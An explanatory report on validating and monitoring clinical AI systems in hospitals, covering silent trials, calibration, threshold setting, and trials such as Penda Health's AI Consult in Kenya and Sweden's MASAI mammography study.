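A system's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women. For all cancers found within 39 months, the system's sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. For only the cancers found at that screening, the system's sensitivity was 91%. The higher figure leaves out the cancers that the readers had missed, most of which the system also missed.

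Many silent trials skip checking the system's output against a clinical diagnosis. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials, and far fewer reported this check than reported measures such as AUROC.

### A silent trial in London

Kelly and colleagues then ran the same system silently at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. Two people normally read each mammogram in Britain, and the system was eventually meant to replace the second reader. The analysis included 9,266 of 10,878 cases.

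The researchers had set the threshold on older data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, they compared how many women the system and the first reader would have called back for further tests.

| Women called back | System | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

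They had wanted the system to exceed the first reader by no more than 2 percentage points. The new threshold achieved this at the first service, but at the second the system still exceeded the first reader by more than 5 points.

The system could still tell cancers from healthy breasts, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data under comparable definitions. Kelly and colleagues blame the excess mainly on eight years of change, including newer machines, human readers who now called back fewer healthy women, and a different mix of cases. In the older data, the system had already called back 10.9% of women imaged on one newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

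The trial was too small to establish much else. It included only 73 cancers, and follow-up was too short to count cancers that appeared between screenings. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing groups of women to within 5 points would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Google developed the system and employs several of the researchers, which makes their frankness about the threshold more credible.

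If the system had gone live with its original setting, it would have called back more than twice as many women as the first reader did, though a panel would have reviewed the disagreements. The silent trial showed this within two weeks, without putting anyone at risk.

### Reading and correcting a calibration plot

For a system that predicts a risk, the hospital should also draw a calibration plot. The horizontal axis shows the predicted risk, and the vertical axis shows how often patients with that prediction turned out to have the condition. If the predictions are correct, the curve lies on the diagonal. A curve below the diagonal means the predicted risks are too high, and a curve above it means they are too low. If the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the predictions are too extreme.

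The calibration curve matters most near the decision threshold. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues) advises checking calibration there as well as overall, since an error between 70% and 80% risk doesn't affect decisions at a clinic that acts at 10%. The number of patients behind each part of the curve also matters, because the far right, where predicted risk is highest, often depends on only a few.

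Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients and finds every predicted risk too high.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed frequency | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 21 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 33 | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 43 | 43.0% | 42.9% |

The model predicted 240 cases, but there were 147. The usual correction is to multiply the odds for each patient by a constant, which statistical software calculates so that the totals agree. Here the constant is one half. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Half of that is 0.125, which converts back to a risk of 0.125 / 1.125, or 11.1%. Multiplying every risk by 0.61, the ratio of actual to predicted cases, would also make the totals agree, but it would turn a predicted risk of 60% into 37% when the true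 figure is about 43%.

The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, but it changes decisions. At a 10% threshold, the uncorrected model flags all 1,000 patients. The corrected model doesn't flag the 400 at lowest risk, which spares 379 healthy patients a false alarm but misses 21 sick ones. The hospital gains overall when one miss is counted as equal to nine false alarms. The hospital should confirm the correction on new patients, because the constant was fitted to these ones.

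### Moving the threshold or retraining the model

The hospital could have made the same decisions by leaving the predictions alone and raising the threshold from 10% to 18%, because patients with a predicted risk of 18% have an actual risk of 10%. Moving the threshold is enough for a yes/no flag if the system still ranks patients well, but the hospital has to correct the predicted risks if clinicians or patients see them.

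The hospital can calculate sensitivity and specificity on its local data at every threshold. If some threshold meets the minimum in the target product profile, the hospital can switch to that threshold and test again. If none does, the system is ranking the patients badly and needs retraining or replacing. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to be enough for moderate shifts, while large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

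A system can miss many cases of disease if its threshold isn't adjusted for local patients. *ORDER-DR* tests a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A threshold that gave 94% sensitivity in one collection of photographs gave 43% in another. A hospital may also need different thresholds for different machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the same threshold flagged 5.0% of cases from one manufacturer's machines and 23.5% from another's.

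A screening programme in Manila raised its threshold for a different reason. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* reports that software that reads chest X-rays was sending 37.5% of people for a laboratory test, when the programme could manage 35%. Staff raised the threshold from 25 to 28 after looking at only 88 people. The rate then stayed between 32% and 34% for months, which the programme could manage. These results don't show how many people with tuberculosis the higher threshold missed.

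Some sellers make local adjustment impossible. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compares two products but could not adjust them locally, because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. A buyer should ask about these before signing. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, expect every hospital to validate locally and think a hospital may move a threshold if the product's specifications allow it. Retraining changes a medical device, so it will almost always involve the seller and a regulator.

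### Adopting, adjusting, restricting or refusing

If the whole confidence interval is above the minimum and staff can handle the alerts, the hospital can adopt the system, although it will still need evidence that acting on the alerts helps patients. If only the threshold or the predicted risks are wrong, the hospital can adjust them and repeat the test. If the interval includes the minimum, the easiest option is usually to extend the silent trial.

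A system may also be good enough for only part of the job. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* tested software that looks for strokes on CT scans. The software raised two false alarms (99.8% specificity) but missed 82 strokes (59.2% sensitivity). A hospital could let such a system move the scans it flags to the front of the queue but forbid staff to treat an unflagged scan as normal. Rejecting a system is the right decision if no threshold meets the minimum or if its results arrive too late to use.

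### Monitoring after adoption

Diagnoses can take months to confirm, so the first signs of trouble usually come from simpler measures. Each week, the hospital can track the number of flags, missing inputs, failed cases and staff overrides, as well as the time from flag to action. Every few months, it can recheck sensitivity, specificity and calibration, both overall and by subgroup, on a sample that includes unflagged patients.

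A control chart helps staff tell a real change from chance. With 1,000 patients a month at 20% prevalence, the invented system should raise about 260 flags, and if nothing has changed, the number will nearly always fall between 218 and 302. A month with 320 flags needs an explanation, such as a new scanner or an influenza outbreak. When an outcome takes a long time to observe, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier one as a warning sign, for example five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

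Software updates need their own test. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a comparison of two versions of one tuberculosis product. The update raised the typical score from 0.35 to 0.61, so keeping the old threshold cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. With a new threshold, the update was not significantly better than the old version. The article recommends locking the version, running each update silently before using it in care, and being able to restore the previous version.

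Once staff act on the alerts, the hospital can no longer assume that the system's measured performance is accurate, because successful treatment makes correct alerts look false. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call such treatments "confounding medical interventions" and turn to causal inference methods to address the problem.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as unlikely to survive, and 60 of them would die even with full treatment. If doctors respond by withholding treatment and 90 die, the share of correct flags rises from 60% to 90% because 30 patients died who would have survived with full treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this problem mathematically. It also shows that, in the situations it studies, a model that is well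 calibrated both before and after adoption is no use for treatment decisions, because outcomes still match the original predictions only if acting on them changed nothing.

Hiding the alerts for a random group of patients would make the measurement fair again, but few clinicians would agree to withhold a warning they believe in. A hospital can more easily keep its silent-trial results as a baseline and record what staff did after each flag. It should also track treatment and outcomes alongside the model's scores. The study of the children's sepsis alert did this across about 600,000 visits. The model performed worse than its seller had reported. After the alert went live, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and fluids started about 17 minutes sooner. The share of septic children who died fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, which could have been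 chance.

The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) calls for fixed triggers for suspension and retirement, along with named clinical and technical owners. Reasonable triggers for an immediate pause include serious harm linked to the system, data attached to the wrong patient, and an unannounced update.

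If performance declines gradually, the hospital can use the confidence interval to decide how to respond. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 85% and the system finds 40 of 50 sick patients in a check. The interval runs from 67% to 89%, which includes the minimum, so the hospital should investigate and collect more cases. If the system finds only 36, the interval runs from 58% to 83%, entirely below the minimum, and the hospital should withdraw the system until someone has fixed it. When a missed case can be fatal, waiting for that much proof takes too long, and pausing the system does little harm if staff can still do the job without it.

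### Testing an assistant built on a language model

An assistant that writes text needs the same plan, silent period and monitoring, but clinicians have to judge its answers. A hospital that wants help with discharge summaries could give the assistant the complete, unedited local records of 300 consecutive patients in an environment approved for confidential data.

Two clinicians should then grade each summary without knowing whether the assistant or a doctor wrote it. Putting all the summaries in the same format helps, since style can reveal who wrote them. The graders need the original record, because a fluent summary can omit an allergy without any sign that something is missing. They should record invented facts and omissions separately, rate each by the harm it could cause, and settle disagreements with a third clinician.

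As in a benchmark test, an average score can hide a dangerous dose, so the committee should see the number of errors at each level of severity and read every severe one. Finding no severe errors in 300 summaries would still be consistent with a true rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 summaries with no severe errors. The assistant may also answer the same request differently on another day, so the hospital should repeat some requests and rerun a fixed set of cases whenever the seller changes the model.

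A clinic can also use a local test to decide which answers a clinician must check. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes an AI consulting doctor whose answers may skip review only if the lower confidence limit on their reliability, estimated from a local sample, is high enough. If single answers aren't reliable enough, the system tries agreement among five answers, and if that fails, a clinician reviews every case. The study used past cases and simulated patients and didn't measure clinicians' review time, so any saving in a real clinic is unproven.

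### Hospitals that lack the staff or data

Most hospitals would struggle to do all of this. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 55 people involved with clinical AI in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Hospitals left doctors out of early decisions to save their time, then ended up with tools that didn't suit the work. Responsibility was often unclear, and introducing a system commonly took many months.

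Awais and Rehman propose minimum checks for radiology departments without data scientists. Before adoption, staff assemble a representative set of local cases and compare the system with radiologists or a better reference standard on each main type of scanner. After adoption, they count alerts, overrides and disagreements. These checks are feasible, but a comparison with radiologists alone can't reveal disease that both they and the system missed, so the department should add some cases with a biopsy or long follow-up.

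Shared services can take over much of the analysis. The American College of Radiology offers AI-LAB for testing products on local images and Assess-AI, a registry for monitoring products in use. Both cover imaging, so a hospital with a sepsis alert or a writing assistant would need something else. Hospital staff still have to confirm the diagnoses and act on a bad result.

Hospitals can use contracts to require more from sellers: access to the scores, notice of every update, the right to keep the old version, and money for an independent test. Sellers shouldn't do the grading themselves. Regulators can enforce such duties for everyone. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers get planned changes to a device approved in advance if they explain how they will validate the changes. But no regulator can check the threshold in every clinic.

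Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that no formal guidelines exist for silent trials. McCradden, whose project is preparing some, wants silent trials to become mandatory. A mandate without funding would probably keep useful tools out of small hospitals or make the trial a formality. Regional testing centres seem more workable, with each hospital confirming the diagnoses of a sample of its own patients.

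The amount of local testing can also vary with the risk. Abdelqader and colleagues ask only for ordinary professional review when an AI assistant drafts patient leaflets, but for local validation and subgroup monitoring when a system raises risk alerts or suggests diagnoses. A hospital that can't manage even the minimum testing can still use tools whose mistakes a clinician will see and correct, but it has no good grounds for letting a system send patients home without a clinician seeing them.

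## Finding out whether using the system helps patients

A system can pass every local test and still not help patients, because they benefit only if someone does something useful with its output. A silent trial can't show whether that happens, since the treating staff never see the output. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians use the system with patients whose clinicians don't.

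### From a correct flag to a better outcome

For a correct flag to help a patient, a clinician has to see it in time, believe it and act on it, and the action has to work. The flag also has to change the patient's care, since clinicians would have treated some of these patients anyway.

In the clinic with 20% prevalence, the invented system correctly flags 180 of the 200 sick patients. The table tracks those 180 patients through each step, using invented rates.

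| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags the patient correctly | 90% of 200 | 180 |
| A clinician sees the flag in time | 80% | 144 |
| The clinician believes it | 75% | 108 |
| The clinician acts on it | 83% | 90 |
| The patient would not have had the same treatment anyway | 40% | 36 |
| The treatment prevents serious harm | 25% | 9 |

The system prevents serious harm to 9 of the 200 sick patients. If staff see, believe and act on its 80 false alarms at the same rates, 40 healthy patients also get a needless intervention.

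A better algorithm would hardly help this clinic. If the system flagged all 200 sick patients, the final figure would rise from 9 to 10. If staff saw every flag in time, it would rise to about 11. If they believed every correct flag they saw, it would rise to 12, although they would probably also believe more false alarms.

Net benefit is a forecast that assumes staff act on every flag. For this system, it was 171 per 1,000 patients at a 10% threshold. The chain is only a rough correction to that figure. Clinicians are most likely to believe a flag when the patient already looks ill, and they would probably have treated that patient anyway, so the real figure could be below 9.

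### AI Consult: fewer errors in the records

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Penda's first AI assistant gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The second version, AI Consult, runs in the background, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each part of the record when the officer finishes it. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means there is optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.

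In early 2025, Penda gave this version to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. After a one-month introduction, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

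The physicians judged records, though, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, so part of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which records contained errors, but random disagreement tends to make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

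The most useful finding for other hospitals is that the alerts made little difference at first. In the first weeks, officers who could see the red alerts left a serious concern unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as officers for whom the tool ran without showing alerts. Some alerts arrived too slowly, and some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. An infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during this period. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but it is unclear whether anyone saw them.

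Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, although the underlying model stayed the same.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those seen by officers with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen by officers without it. Chance could explain the difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. They were less likely to do so if the officer had given them inappropriate medicines, presumably because they had got the medicines they wanted.

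### AI Consult: the randomised trial

A later trial, run between April and July 2025, was designed around patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Physicians then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care or had a missed diagnosis. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

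Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These raw rates make the tool look slightly harmful, but it looks helpful after adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

The likely reason is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the difference between the groups' raw totals partly reflects differences between clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

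| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 / 2,400 = 3.0% | 48 / 1,200 = 4.0% |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 / 1,600 = 0.75% | 28 / 2,800 = 1.0% |
| Both clinics together | 84 / 4,000 = 2.1% | 76 / 4,000 = 1.9% |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but its overall failure rate is higher because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model compares officers within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so a busy officer with many failures has less influence than in the raw totals.

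The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, but it is uncertain. Its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The estimate is equivalent to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the data are also compatible with no benefit. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about $8 in model fees for each failure avoided.

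The trial was too small to settle the question because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from advice that officers may ignore. They partly blame a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the group without the tool had the 2.0% rate they had planned for. Under their planning assumptions, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect a 23% reduction. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer, so detecting a modest change in those would take more than 100,000. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it.

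### Where the chain broke in Kenya

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, neutral in 4% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

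The advice was therefore usually sound, and more of the benefit was lost afterwards, when officers didn't follow it. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a stronger one would probably detect more problems, but it wouldn't make officers follow the advice. The review covered only red alerts, so it could not find problems that AI Consult had failed to detect.

The same panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Yet the trial found no clear change in antibiotic prescribing for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or referral of malnourished children. Some of these patient groups were small, but this again suggests that the tool improved the records more than the care.

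Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups, so even good advice could do little to change the outcome. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions clear up by themselves.

Fourteen days may also be too short. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Most of the benefit to a child like him would come months or years after the trial's follow-up ended.

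The researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool. Of the patients analysed, 14 with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were hospitalised. These numbers are too small to rule out a rare danger.

### The MASAI trial of mammography screening

In Sweden's MASAI trial, the AI system's output affected patients more directly. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of research on doctors who use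 AI, covers that earlier analysis too.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so an upper limit below 1.20 was enough to conclude that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. They couldn't conclude that it was better, because the interval includes 1. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer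 cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but the difference could be due to chance.

The 29% rise in cancers found at screening is the stronger result, but its value to patients is less certain. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If these differences are accurate, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused illness (overdiagnosis), in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, because they count as correctly found.

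An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra detection is a benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to harm the patient. The next round of screening should help settle the question. If the software only led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round.

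Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), adds that the trial tested one system in one country with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The silent trial in London shows why a new machine could matter, because a threshold set on older data flagged far too many women for recall there.

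MASAI still supports adoption in a service like Sweden's. It showed that radiologists could cut their reading workload by almost half without a meaningful rise in interval cancers. The risk score changed the workflow by itself, so this benefit didn't depend on anyone noticing or believing an alert. Women the radiologists recalled entered an existing diagnostic pathway.

The ScreenTrustMRI trial also tied a risk score to a definite action, an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI system rated as high-risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had the scan. This is good evidence for scanning the women the system selects, but by itself it doesn't show that the system selects them better than a simpler rule, such as one based on breast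 density.

### How clinicians perform with AI

A clinician with a good system doesn't automatically perform as well as the system. Sánchez discusses a trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Results are better for narrow visual tasks. In one colonoscopy trial, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients when software highlighted possible polyps, compared with 40% without it. Sánchez concludes that AI help improves doctors' performance in well-defined detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis, and acknowledges that the conclusion about diagnosis rests on a single trial. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the review covered only physicians and so left out the Kenyan clinical officers, whose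 diagnoses in live care were rated better with AI Consult.

Wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would alone. In experiments that Sánchez reviews, the accuracy of doctors reading images fell sharply when the system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians with AI training. Most of these studies were small or artificial, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain.

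The effect matters most when a system moves to a new hospital. Suppose a radiologist classifies 80% of scans correctly when working alone, 92% when the system's advice is right, and 45% when its advice is wrong.

| Share of scans on which the system is right | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (seller's study) | 80% | 87% |
| 70% (hospital with different scanners) | 80% | 78% |

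The same radiologist gains 7 points from the system in the first setting and loses 2 in the second. The break-even point is just under 75%. A committee should therefore ask for clinicians' results separately for cases the system got right and cases it got wrong. It should also be wary of assurances that a doctor checks every output, because the errors that matter are the ones the doctor checks and still accepts.

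### Whether doctors lose skills

Clinicians who get used to AI help may also do worse without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Across these 1,443 procedures, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

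A fall of 6 percentage points is large, but the study's design can't show that AI caused it. The study compared two periods and didn't include a group of doctors who had never used the software, so a change in patients or workload could have produced some or all of the drop. It also can't separate lost skill from lower concentration on the days when the software was off, and it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

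A newer prospective trial found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 procedures by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 31.9% before they used the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they stopped. The difference between the first and last figures could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that their skill changed. The experienced doctors' results didn't change noticeably at any stage.

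This is reassuring but not conclusive. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it, and doctors who don't rely on a tool have little reason to lose skill. With only 13 doctors, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect.

Officers may have learned from using AI Consult. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. Officers with the tool may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. A hospital could find out which by switching the tool off for some sessions and having experts assess the care, which would also reveal any loss of skill.

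### Accurate predictions that harm patients

An accurate prediction can also harm patients when clinicians act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives the example of radiotherapy that eases symptoms in people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

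Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and the hospital used to treat them all.

| Alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC goes up because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A monitoring team that watched only the AUROC would report an improvement.

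A falling AUROC doesn't prove harm either, because successful treatment makes correct predictions look wrong. The paper works out what a change in AUROC means in four simple situations.

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
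| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

These rules hold only if the model sorts patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone alike and the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet these conditions, and the researchers recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model adopted without proper testing may have done harm. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, so the paper proves that the danger exists but doesn't show how common it is.

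The practice it warns about does occur, however. The researchers mention a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer that doctors use to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile. The risk is greatest for models like the one for neurocritical care, where a pessimistic prediction could lead staff to withdraw life support. Measuring how well such a model predicts cannot establish that it is safe to use, so the paper recommends a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

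### When a trial is worth its cost

Large trials are expensive. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a new English mammography trial will cost £10 million for nearly 700,000 women over three years, or about £14 per woman. Recruitment has begun, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The price is reasonable for a national programme, which will apply the answer to millions of later screenings, but a single hospital choosing software to draft letters couldn't justify a similar expense.

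The case for a trial is strongest when the system would lead staff to withhold treatment or start a risky one, or when its benefit depends on how clinicians respond to it. The case is also stronger before a system is widely used, since hospitals rarely want to switch off an alert that staff depend on.

A hospital can sometimes run a trial cheaply. If it can introduce a system on only half of its wards at first, it can choose those wards at random and compare outcomes that it already records. It should randomise wards or clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who learns from the alerts will also treat patients in the comparison group differently. This design needs more patients, 50% more by the Kenyan trial's calculation. It also needs enough wards, because with only one in each group, nobody can tell the system's effect from the ward's. The hospital should also balance the groups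 within each site, as Penda did in its first study, because uneven groups made the later trial's result much harder to interpret.

Comparing outcomes before and after adoption is easier but weaker, because staffing, patients and other policies change as well. After the children's sepsis alert launched, children received antibiotics ten minutes sooner, but another change at the same time may have been responsible. Following a similar ward without the system over the same period makes the comparison more convincing.

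Weaker evidence is enough when earlier research has already established the other steps between the system's output and a benefit to patients. If a system finds the same disease in the same kind of patient as an existing test, and trials have shown that treating those patients helps, the hospital mainly needs to check that the system works locally and that staff act on its results.

That reasoning fails if the system finds different patients. Doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, but software that finds more adenomas may not have the same effect. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that many of the additional adenomas are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. Doctors who use the software also remove 11–39% more growths that were never going to become cancer.

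AI Consult is a borderline case for a larger trial. Model fees for Penda's 400,000 visits a year would be about $16,000, probably far less than the cost of a trial with 100,000 patients. Staff time could be a bigger expense. In the 2025 study, the typical visit took 3.4 minutes longer with the tool, which would add up to about 23,000 hours a year. The later trial, however, found a median visit length of 11 minutes in both groups. Penda can reasonably keep using a cheap tool that may help and has shown no sign of harm. A health ministry choosing between the tool and hiring more clinical officers has a better reason to pay for the larger trial.

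A hospital that adopts the system without a trial can still measure the steps between the flag and the treatment. For 200 consecutive flags, staff can record whether a clinician opened the flag in time, what the clinician did next and whether treatment had already begun. If treatment had already begun for 150 of those patients, the system can have sped up treatment for at most 50.

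## Explaining performance and benefit to clinicians and patients

After testing, a hospital committee may know how many patients a system flags, how many it misses and whether the flags change anyone's treatment. The clinicians and patients who receive the flags usually know none of this. Even a well-chosen system can do harm if a nurse mistakes a flag for a diagnosis, or a patient assumes that no flag means an all-clear. The hospital therefore has to explain its findings in a form that busy or worried people can use.

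### What clinicians want to know

For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. They asked participants what they had been told about AI tools and what they would have liked to know. They then showed everyone three existing formats for describing a model, each filled in for the same example.

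Both groups cared most about which patients' data the developers had used to train the model, because a clinician has to judge whether their own patient resembles those patients. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at stage N1, a measure of spread to the lymph nodes, would suit a patient at stage N2. Clinicians also wanted to know which groups the data left out, such as pregnant women.

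The AUROC meant little to the clinicians without context. One said that a model scoring 0.88 isn't good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what each measure meant but couldn't tell whether a given value was good. They preferred to see false positives and false negatives at thresholds that matter for treatment.

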